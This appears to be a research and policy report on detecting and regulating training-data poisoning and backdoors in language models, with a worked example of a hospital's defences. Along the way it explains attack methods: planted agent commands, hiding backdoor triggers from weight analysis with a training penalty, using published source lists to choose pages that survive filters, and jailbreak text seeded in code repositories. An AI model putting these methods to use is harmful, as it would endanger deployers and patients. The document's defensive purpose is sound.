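A program makes an integrity hash by putting every bit of a file through a fixed series of calculations. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A user who downloads a dataset can run the same program and compare the result with the hash that the maintainer published.

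Checking downloaded pictures against the dataset maintainer's hashes exposes split-view poisoning, provided the maintainer computed the hashes while the original pictures were still at their addresses. The check also produces false alarms, because website owners resize and compress pictures for innocent reasons and a hash mismatch doesn't show why a picture changed.

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash published next to it. A signed dataset record guards against this. The maintainer records the data's hash, source and date, then digitally signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If an employee edits the stored data after the filters have run, the data will no longer match the record, and changing the record as well would make the signature invalid.

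An employee who holds the signing key can sign a new record for altered data. To detect this, the developer needs copies of earlier records stored where the employee cannot access them. Even then, an investigator learns only that the data changed, and training data often changes for legitimate reasons.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software used to build an AI system. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that links signed records together. Each dataset has an entry with its hash, location, licence and last access time. Another entry groups the datasets used in one training run, and further entries cover the training code, the settings and the finished weights. An investigator can trace a model back to its data, or search for other models that used a dataset with the same hash.

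Safronov and colleagues released software for producing these records, but they evaluated the design by argument and did not attack a dataset to test what the system would detect. They discussed four uses, including declaring training data and detecting poisoning, and compared their design with model cards (descriptions that developers publish with their models) and two existing formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX.

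Their comparison credits the design with detecting poisoning, but it can do so only if the poisoning alters data that someone has already recorded. The comparison also understates the older formats. Its summary table lists them as unable to detect dataset tampering, although, according to the text, both can hold hashes. The design's actual improvement over them is the signed link between a particular dataset and a particular model. Safronov and colleagues themselves caution that "trusted" data is not necessarily secure.

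In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) extended CycloneDX for the secure computer systems in which researchers analyse confidential health or financial records. Software agents list the programs a job uses, look them up in public databases of known security flaws, and hash the model and its results. Radanliev and colleagues tested this with a small model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated version of such a system. They report 98.7% reproducibility, 96.2% precision in matching programs to known flaws, and 63% less manual oversight.

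These results are useful to a hospital's IT department, but none of them measures protection against poisoned data. The new fields include hashes of the model, its software container and its output, while the training data field holds a description of the source and access conditions. That description would still be accurate if someone altered a few hundred patient records. A poisoned dataset also won't appear in a database of known flaws until someone discovers the poisoning.

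### Attested training runs

An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was made. In *TAIBOM*, attestations support the whole chain of records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes how an organisation could use them to decide which models to allow.

The training system records the hashes of the datasets and the versions of the code and other software. When training ends, it adds timestamps, a checksum of the logs and the hash of the final weights, then signs the whole record. A customer that receives the model recomputes the hash of the weights and checks the signature. A program called a promotion gate then allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine.

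If a bank's programmers download an unsigned model in a file format that can run hidden code when opened, a provenance gate would quarantine it and list what was missing. This would stop some careless downloads, but an attacker can sign a model too, so a signature is useful only if the bank has a reason to trust the signer.

Attestation would also expose direct edits to a finished model's neurons, because any edit changes the hash of the weights, and it could expose a switch of datasets between approval and training. But an insider who controls the training system could make it sign a false statement. Repeating the training would be a strong check, but it is expensive, and large training runs rarely give exactly the same weights twice.

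Tan and colleagues have only proposed the promotion gate. They plan to test it on malicious software packages, dangerous files from Hugging Face and models with backdoors, but they report no results. They acknowledge that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

The table assumes that every tool works as intended and that people check the results.

| What the attacker does | What would expose it |
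|---|---|
| Replaces a picture after the maintainer has listed it | The hash in the published list |
| Edits the stored dataset without the signing key | The hash in the signed record |
| Edits the dataset and signs a new record | An older record kept elsewhere |
| Trains the model on a dataset nobody approved | The dataset's hash in the attestation, if the attacker doesn't control the training system |
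| Edits the weights after training | The weights' hash in the attestation |
| Publishes a poisoned page before the crawl | Nothing in the records |
| Takes a job writing example answers and poisons them | Nothing in the records, though they may identify the worker later |

A perfect provenance record can prove that a comment came from a certain page on a certain date, but not that the comment is harmless. If the page was already poisoned when the crawler arrived, the hash will only show whether the poisoned text has changed since then.

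### A common vocabulary for data

Records are easier to use if everyone fills in the same fields. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, has written provenance standards for this purpose. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 of the Alliance's members, including American Express, Mastercard, Humana and Pfizer, helped write version 1.0.0, published in July 2024. Jotup's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards*, a repost of the Alliance's original announcement, lists eight kinds of information: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage.

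In March 2025, *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance’s Data Provenance* (2025), from the international standards organisation OASIS Open, announced that a new committee would develop the Alliance's provenance fields into formal technical standards. Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat sponsored the committee's launch. OASIS Open's *Data Provenance (DPS) TC* notes that Hugging Face has already included the fields in its model cards. But developers fill in model cards themselves, and Safronov and colleagues point out that nothing in the cards enforces a check.

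The standards mainly address commercial and legal problems. OASIS Open argues that companies delay AI projects because they cannot answer basic questions about rights and sourcing, and that they overpay for poor data. It wants labels for whole databases and for individual tables and columns. These would suit a bank that buys a table of house prices from a supplier, but they would suit a web crawl less well, because almost every page has a different author and a single label for the crawl would not identify who wrote a poisoned page.

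None of the eight headings covers whether the data is true or whether its author meant harm. The gardener could complete all of them honestly for her pages about the Ottering Blue.

### How much an auditor would have to read

If records can't identify poisoned text, an auditor could look at the text itself. Nobody can read a whole pretraining dataset, so the auditor would take a random sample. For *k* poisoned documents in a collection of *N*, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

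P(found) = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

The largest models that Souly and colleagues poisoned trained on 260 billion tokens. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, that is 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A sample of 4,000, the minimum for human review in China's technical document, has about a 0.4% chance of including a poisoned document. An auditor would need to sample about 3.1 million documents for a 95% chance of including one. Reading them at three minutes each would take 155,000 hours, or about a year's work for 80 people.

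The table applies the formula to other attacks, again assuming 1,000 tokens for an ordinary document.

| Attack | Poisoned documents | All documents | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | 250 | 260 million | 0.4% | 3.1 million |
| The same number in 20.7 trillion tokens | 250 | 20.7 billion | 0.005% | 250 million |
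| Vaccine misinformation | 2,000 | 100 million | 7.7% | 150,000 |
| Command planted in an agent | 500,000 | 100 million | Nearly 100% | 600 |

An auditor has to read a random sample of about 1.2% of a collection, whatever its size, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant, a larger dataset therefore gives the auditor more to read without making the attack any harder. The command that Hu and colleagues planted, however, required so much poison that even a very modest audit would probably have included some of it. Sampling works best against attacks that need a lot of text, which on present evidence include the most dangerous one.

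An auditor who samples documents will find a poisoned one only if the sample includes it and the reader recognises it. Several hundred random tokens would stand out, but a fluent article about vaccines might not unless the reader knew the subject. A reader might also mistake poisoned text about setting up a company's computers for ordinary documentation. If readers recognise only half of the poisoned documents they see, the auditor needs a sample twice as large.

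A classifier could read every document, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, it would raise about 260,000 false alarms in a collection of 260 million. People would then have to search the flagged documents for at most 250 poisoned ones.

Provenance records can greatly narrow the search. An auditor might use them to select pages from domains that changed hands shortly before a crawl. If these pages made up 1% of the collection and contained all 250 poisoned documents, a sample of 31,000 of them would give the same 95% chance of finding at least one. But the auditor has to guess correctly where to look, and this search would miss poisoned comments left on long-established blogs.

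A computer can check a dataset for later tampering by recomputing every hash, so auditors don't need to sample. A single altered file would show up however large the dataset was.

### After someone reports a poisoned page

Provenance records are most useful after someone has found the poisoned data. In the 2028 example, the developer looks up the website's address and finds every version of the dataset that includes its pages. The developer then uses the attestations to identify the models trained on those versions, and sales records to identify the banks that use those models. Without these records, the developer might have to choose between warning every customer and warning none of them.

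For this to work, the developer must keep the text as well as the hashes. A hash can identify only exact copies of a page, because changing one word produces a completely different hash. Removing a source by its address also misses copies on other sites, such as those of the Chinese state media articles that Waight and colleagues traced.

Deleting the pages protects the next model but doesn't repair one already trained on them. Developers save copies of a model during training, and in principle they could resume from a copy saved before the first poisoned document appeared. This would help if the poison arrived late, as in a batch of fine-tuning examples from a contractor. But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through pretraining, the first appears on average after about 0.4% of the training, so the developer would have to repeat nearly all of it.

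A cheaper remedy is to train the model against the planted behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did with their German backdoor. A developer that still has the poisoned text can often use it to work out what to correct. But *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes complete removal as an unsolved problem. The methods tested reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain the model was clean.

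Records also help assign responsibility. They can show who approved a source, whether the developer skipped a check, and whether the fault came from the vendor's data or the bank's own fine-tuning examples.

### Rewriting documents before training

A developer can also try to remove poison without finding it. Filters that score only style and quality do little against it, but rewriting is more effective because it changes every document.

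*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning data. For each training example, the software finds similar examples in a trusted collection, and a language model rewrites the original using them as a guide. The developer then fine-tunes on the rewritten data. The researchers tried five backdoor attacks on four models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. A successful attack made the model comply with a harmful request when the trigger appeared.

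The table gives the average attack success rate and, for one attack on the largest model, the total time for rewriting, training and testing.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% | 6.5 |
| Rewriting with safety instructions only | 40.2% | 5.3 |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 |
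| CROW, which changes the fine-tuning method | 68.6% | 9.2 |

Rewriting with trusted examples did best on average and did not reduce the models' average scores on seven general tests. It also helped against poison without a trigger. In that experiment, 2% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, and the share of harmful requests the largest model complied with rose from 2.1% to 72.0% without rewriting, compared with 33.4% with it.

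These are large improvements, but a backdoor that works nearly a third of the time is a serious fault. The attacks may also have been fairly easy for a rewriter to remove, because harmful answers are easy to recognize. A careful rewriter would probably keep the attacker's command in Hu and colleagues' prose documents, just as most product claims survived when Graf and colleagues paraphrased web pages. Nobody has shown that rewriting protects a pretrained model against false medical claims. Rewriting trillions of tokens would also take far longer than the extra two minutes in the table.

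Rewriting also complicates the records because a rewritten document has a new hash, so the developer can't trace it to the original without recording a link between them. The rewriting model could also have been poisoned.

### Scanning finished models

A developer that no longer has the training data can still examine the model. Reese and colleagues describe two main methods. In weight analysis, the defender looks for unusual patterns in the model's parameters without running it. This is fast, and works best on small models when there are clean models to compare them with. In trigger inversion, the defender works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that sets off a backdoor. This needs much more computation, but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

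In one TrojAI competition on language models, every backdoor trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. The organisers then tried these detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Performance varied widely and, at worst, was about the same as guessing. Weaker backdoors had made much less difference in an earlier competition on models that answer questions.

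This result is worrying for agents because, even at its most reliable, the command Hu and colleagues planted would count as a weak backdoor in this test.

Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), uses trigger inversion and exploits the fact that poisoned models often memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue the text, using 510 different settings. The scanner then searches the output for recurring strings and tests them as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the model's answer more predictable and very different from its normal one, and to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner checks whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour.

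The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with a backdoor that made them produce a fixed sentence. On a harder task, in which the trigger made a model write insecure code, it detected five of six. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still pass all 13 about one time in twenty.

Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasise that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is true of the search, but the last step used one score designed for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A bank worried about data theft would need a score designed to detect it. The researchers also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion parameters. A much larger model pretrained on data containing 250 poisoned documents may not reproduce them as readily.

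*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a poisoned model whose trigger was a topic, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This did not test the whole scanner, which prompts the model differently, but it suggests that memorised text may reveal little about a trigger that can take many forms.

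Weight analysis has also improved, at least on small models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared fine-tuned models with their original versions and ranked every token by how unusually the fine-tuning changed the model's response to it. This method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty for showing this pattern. The method missed the trigger in all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Someone who uploads a finished model can add such a penalty, but an outsider who only publishes web pages can't. The method also needs a clean original for comparison, which doesn't exist if the poison was in the pretraining data.

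Other tests suggest that it is easier to flag a poisoned model than to find its backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The search often turned up jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training without any poisoning. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with the planted behaviour and tried to work out what triggered it. They succeeded on simple backdoors but failed on more realistic ones.

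A hospital that rents its model cannot use most of these methods. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model that customers reach only over the internet. The developer would have to run the scan and give the hospital the result. In Tan and colleagues' design, a signed release can include the results of security scans, and the signature would prove that the result applies to the model the developer scanned. But the hospital cannot hash the weights on the vendor's computers, so it would have to trust that they belong to the same model.

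## Arguments for and against mandatory provenance and auditing

A hospital that can't check a vendor's statements about training data might reasonably want the law to require someone to check them. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to check such statements, but they disagree about what developers should record, who should see the records and whether the law should compel anyone.

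### The main proposals

In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, written for the University of Southampton in October 2025, Sackley argues that Britain should treat provenance as national infrastructure. He objects that safety audits examine a model's outputs but not its training data, that no single public body is responsible for the integrity of that data, and that Britain has no standard or certification process for trusted training datasets.

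The last complaint was only partly right, because the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was already nine months old and covers records of scraped data. In April 2025, ETSI had published a technical specification based on the code. In December, the specification became a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse.

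But neither the code nor the standard defines a trusted dataset, and neither came with a certification scheme. techUK, a trade association, reported after the standard's adoption that ETSI was still developing a way to assess companies' compliance. Sackley also wants proof that training data is "clean", but no record can prove that.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that regulators should set and enforce minimum provenance standards for major developers. Several of them work on the Data Provenance Initiative, in which AI and legal experts trace the sources and licences of popular datasets. They are mainly concerned with copyright, consent, privacy and bias. A developer with a compelling business reason for secrecy could publish aggregate statistics instead of its full records.

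Some civil society groups also favour mandatory rules. The ODI, a British data policy institute, quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that regulators should "compel mandatory model and dataset documentation and disclosure" for both pretraining and fine-tuning. The British government has so far kept its code voluntary. In its consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the code, but that doesn't show how many would accept a legal duty.

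Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, prefer voluntary standards to mandatory audits. Under their proposal, the US standards agency NIST would define three levels of protection, the lowest against attackers with up to $1 million and about ten skilled people, and the highest against a state willing to spend nearly $1 billion. Government agencies could then require a certain level when they buy a model. They also want the government to fund teams that try to break into developers' systems and poison their models. Participation might become mandatory from the third year for developers with large federal contracts.

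### The case for a mandate

Deployers cannot inspect the training data of the models they rent. Only a few companies sell the leading models and none discloses much, so buyers who refuse to deal with secretive vendors are unlikely to make a law unnecessary. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's early filings under California's law contained only general descriptions. A legal minimum for disclosure would protect a small hospital with no bargaining power as much as a large bank. The hospital would still need someone to interpret the records, so it makes more sense to send them to a specialist auditor.

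Developers also bear only part of the harm from a poisoned model. A leading developer might have to restart training, which Banerjee and Aarne call financially catastrophic. That risk gives developers a strong reason to prevent poisoning, but also a reason to avoid looking hard for it in a finished model and to keep quiet if they find it. Patients who get bad advice will rarely be able to trace it to the model's training data. This argument therefore supports a duty to report poisoning at least as strongly as a duty to keep records.

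Sackley is right that output tests can miss backdoors, and Banerjee and Aarne agree, but his argument is weaker than it looks because provenance records miss backdoors too. It implies that developers should search their training data and let independent experts scan the model's weights. Records would only help developers decide where to search.

The best argument for mandatory provenance is that records make recovery and liability possible. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the facial recognition company Everalbum to delete its algorithms, partly because the company could not show where it had obtained valid consent. A developer that knows which models were trained on a bad source may be able to withdraw only those models. A hospital that sues a developer also needs a way to show that a poisoned page was in the training data.

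Sceptics can reply that records are useless until someone discovers an attack, and that a confirmed attack on a commercial model through web text is hard to find. Banerjee and Aarne believe one has already happened. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, was trained on it and would then bypass its safety rules. Their source is an account the researcher co-wrote. Without the training data, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model learned the text or looked it up. DeepSeek could probably settle the question quickly if it kept the addresses and dates of its sources.

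### False assurance and cost

A poisoned dataset can have perfect records because records don't reveal intent. Longpre and colleagues warn that a poor standard could give "a false sense of security", and a hospital manager might well read "audited" as "safe". Because nobody can honestly certify that a web crawl contains no poison, regulators could reduce this risk by limiting auditors to claims they can support, such as that a developer keeps complete records and can trace a page.

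Tracing is also fairly easy to test. The auditor picks 100 documents at random from the stored training data and asks the developer where each came from, when it was collected and which models trained on it. The auditor then checks the answers against the original logs. If 3% of the developer's records were faulty, the chance of drawing 100 sound ones would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect result would therefore be good evidence that fewer than about 3% are faulty.

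Longpre and colleagues also worry that an onerous standard would hurt small developers and so benefit large ones. They give no figures, but some costs are easy to estimate. The estimates in the table are for Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data and assume 1,000 tokens per document, storage at $20 per terabyte per month, and auditing at $50 per hour.

| Requirement | Approximate cost |
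|---|---|
| Store each document's address, date and hash (0.9 terabytes) | $18 a month |
| Store the full text (24 terabytes) | $480 a month |
| Trace 100 documents, at half an hour each | $2,500 per audit |
| Read enough documents for a 95% chance of finding one of 250 poisoned ones | $177 million |

Reading enough of the data would cost more than sixty times the $2.75 million it cost to train the larger Olmo 3 model. A law that required such a search would put open developers out of business, while the storage for good records costs almost nothing. These estimates leave out engineers, lawyers and the auditor's preparation, which would probably cost far more than the storage.

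Provenance records are easiest to keep for a web crawl, because the crawler can log the address and time automatically. They take more work for collections assembled from hundreds of other datasets. Longpre and colleagues found that Common Crawl's records were accurate but contained little detail, while the Data Provenance Initiative's detailed records required expert labour. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warns that developers who build on other people's datasets or pretrained models may be unable in practice to check the licences or find personal data.

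Open developers such as the Allen Institute for AI already publish their training data, so they have done much of what a provenance mandate would require. Compliance would be hardest for small firms that adapt a downloaded model whose maker disclosed nothing. A fair rule would require these firms to document their own additions and pass on any provenance records they received. Exempting small firms completely would be a mistake, because a hospital may well use one of their products to read X-rays.

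### Trade secrets and copyright suits

Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. California's data disclosure law, AB 2013, has no provisions to protect such secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law, arguing that it unconstitutionally takes xAI's trade secrets and compels speech. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports that a federal court denied the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing.

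Copyright gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data. A developer that lists a collection of pirated books gives the books' authors evidence for a lawsuit, and Orr argues that such suits have encouraged secrecy. Longpre and colleagues suggest that legal authorities consider a "safe harbor" that would give legal protection to companies that disclose the necessary information. Book authors could fairly object to losing a claim in return for disclosure that the law could require anyway.

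Keeping records confidential would protect trade secrets from competitors, but a court could still order the developer to hand over the records. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer to keep none. This is a serious problem for Banerjee and Aarne's voluntary approach, because the developers with the most questionable data have the strongest reason to opt out.

### What an attacker could do with a list of sources

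Publishing exact sources could also help an attacker choose targets. Carlini and colleagues checked published lists of image addresses and found expired domains they could buy. For text, the most dangerous disclosure would be a list of every page that passed a developer's filters.

Graf and colleagues found that a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it, so an attacker with such a list could concentrate on pages that had survived before. If nearly all of these pages survived again, a rough estimate from their figures is that the attacker would need about 350 pages (250 ÷ 0.719) to get 250 comments into the training data, instead of about 6,300. This assumes that the developer uses the same pages and filters again and that no moderator deletes the comments. Even if those assumptions are too generous, a full list would remove one of the attacker's main uncertainties.

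A list of large domains reveals much less. An attacker could guess most of the names, and the list doesn't show which of a site's pages passed the filters. Publishing the filters is riskier, because an attacker can test text against them in advance. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record page addresses and times but keep their filtering methods secret. Orr, who is more concerned with bias and accountability, regrets that companies don't reveal how their crawlers choose pages. That information would help researchers understand whose writing a model favours, but it would also help an attacker decide where to publish.

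Keeping training data secret is only a modest defence. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the rest of the training data, and their backdoor still survived once the poisoned documents were in the dataset. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from searching the data for poison. Zhang and colleagues could find a maze page in FineWeb, and Waight and colleagues could find state propaganda in CulturaX, because anyone can search those datasets.

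The security risk is a good reason to keep detailed records confidential, but not to avoid keeping them. The public could see a general summary, while regulators and approved auditors could search the full list of pages and examine the filters. Approved researchers could look for poisoned data under the same conditions. A hospital would learn whether a particular suspicious page was in the training data, without seeing the rest. Developers might publish the full list after retiring a model, although many of the same pages could still be in use.

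Even a lookup service should answer only requests that an auditor or regulator has approved, because an attacker who could ask about any page would learn whether their own poison had passed the filters. Confidential audits also require the public to trust the auditor. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for the regulator to choose the auditor and charge the developer.

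### Alternatives to regulating the data

Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. They suggest isolating the agent from other systems, giving it as few permissions as possible, using software to screen commands before they run and requiring a person to approve risky ones. They did not test these measures. The four guardrail models in *Malice in Agentland* failed to stop data leaks, so a hospital shouldn't rely on another model to recognise harm. A fixed list of network addresses that the agent may contact is cruder but more dependable.

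Monitoring a chatbot's actions would not help against false claims in its medical advice, because its only action is to write an answer. Hu and colleagues themselves conclude that an agent's security should include the provenance of its pretraining data, alongside monitoring.

Contracts can cover both data and actions. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* recommends that customers negotiate rights to audit the vendor or request documents, warranties about data integrity, deadlines for reporting incidents and a clear division of liability. These terms are sensible, but a small hospital may not get them from a large developer unless it buys jointly with others. The law firm also suggests a maximum age for training data. This could increase the risk of poisoning, because text written before anyone thought of attacking language models is probably safer than recent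 web pages.

Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm they fail to prevent, but let them choose their precautions. However, if a hospital needs the developer's records to win a lawsuit, the developer has a reason not to keep any. Courts could presume that a poisoned source was in the training data unless the developer showed otherwise. This would encourage developers to keep good records, though it might be harsh on a small developer that adapted someone else's model.

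Incident reporting could warn other developers before they train on the same poisoned pages. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where developers and US security agencies would exchange these reports. They caution that competition law may not clearly protect companies that share details of poisoning attacks, so the government would have to provide that protection. Incident reports would be most useful to developers that keep provenance records.

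Regulated sectors could also do their own testing, and hospitals and banks are better placed than developers to do some of it. An attacker targeting a particular bank would probably choose a trigger that occurs in that bank's work, such as a file path containing its name. The bank could give the agent copies of its routine tasks on an isolated computer and watch for unexpected connections. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the ordinary trigger produced the attacker's command on 50.9% of single tries. Five different setup requests containing that trigger would therefore reveal the backdoor about 97% of the time (1 − 0.491⁵), although this method would miss a rare trigger.

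A bank can also have models from different developers check each other's work, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest for government agencies. This should help against a saboteur inside one developer. It would help less against poisoned web pages, because several developers may have trained on the same pages.

### A scheme for one hospital

Suppose a hospital uses three AI systems. It rents a general model that drafts letters and works as an agent for its programmers. It has fine-tuned a smaller model on 2,000 past insurance claims to suggest billing codes. It has trained a third on its own X-rays and reports to detect signs of pneumonia. ETSI has an implementation guide for situations like these, and its *A world first* (2026) mentions a hospital chatbot and a fraud detection system among its examples. The illustrative scheme below is aimed specifically at poisoning.

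The hospital should ask the rented model's vendor to keep the address, date and text of every document, and to answer within five working days when a regulator forwards a question about a suspicious page. The vendor should also provide the results of an annual tracing test and a backdoor scan by an independent auditor, and report any poisoning it discovers within three days. One auditor's report could serve all the vendor's customers, which would cost far less than having every hospital send its own auditor. The hospital shouldn't ask for a list of sources, because it couldn't usefully check the list and might leak it.

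The hospital should run the programmers' agent under an account that cannot read patient records and can contact only approved addresses. A person should approve any command that installs software. The letter-drafting system needs much lighter controls, provided that staff read each letter and the system cannot send anything.

For the billing model, the hospital should record who wrote or changed each of the 2,000 examples, and someone else should read them all, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each. Reading only a small sample would be risky, because ten poisoned examples among about 1,000 changed some models' answers in *PoisonForge*. The hospital's internal audit department could check that the review took place and that the hashes still match. The hospital should also keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so that it can return to a clean version if its own examples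 caused the fault.

For the pneumonia model, the most important safeguard is an append-only log of every change to the training records. The hospital should also set aside 1,000 old X-rays whose diagnoses later tests confirmed, and store them where the people who maintain the training data can't alter them. It should compare each retrained model with its predecessor on these cases. A new model that missed one extra case in a hundred would make about ten more errors, few enough for a radiologist to examine individually. The set must include enough patients from each major group, or an attack on one group could go unnoticed. An outside specialist should repeat these checks every two or three years.

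A bank could apply the same approach to a fraud model, but would need to test the model after every monthly retraining. The protected test set should include confirmed frauds of rare types, which are the easiest for a gang to disguise.

The clearest reasons to repeat an examination ahead of schedule are a report that someone has poisoned a source, a failed hash check and an unexplained change in test results. Under the ETSI standard, developers should treat a major update as a new model and test it again. The hospital should do the same when it gives an agent a new permission or starts buying examples from a new contractor. While it investigates, the hospital can withdraw the agent's permissions and keep using the letter-drafting system with extra care.

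Only the vendor's part of this scheme needs a new law, because the hospital can do the rest itself. The evidence is stronger for some parts than for others, and no study has tested the whole scheme.

| Measure | What the evidence supports | What is a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can do | A planted command is harmless if it cannot run or reach the attacker's address | Which commands need a person's approval |
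| Test the agent on the hospital's own tasks | Hu and colleagues' ordinary trigger worked on about half of single tries in their largest model | Whether an attacker would use a trigger that appears in those tasks |
| Require vendors to keep traceable records | An address and date make a reported page easier to find | The five-day deadline, the annual audit and whether the benefit justifies a law |
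| Read all the fine-tuning examples | Small numbers of poisoned examples can change a model's behaviour | Whether a reader would recognise subtle poison |
| Keep a protected set of confirmed X-rays | Comparing models on the same cases can reveal a general decline | The size of the set and how well it covers targeted attacks |
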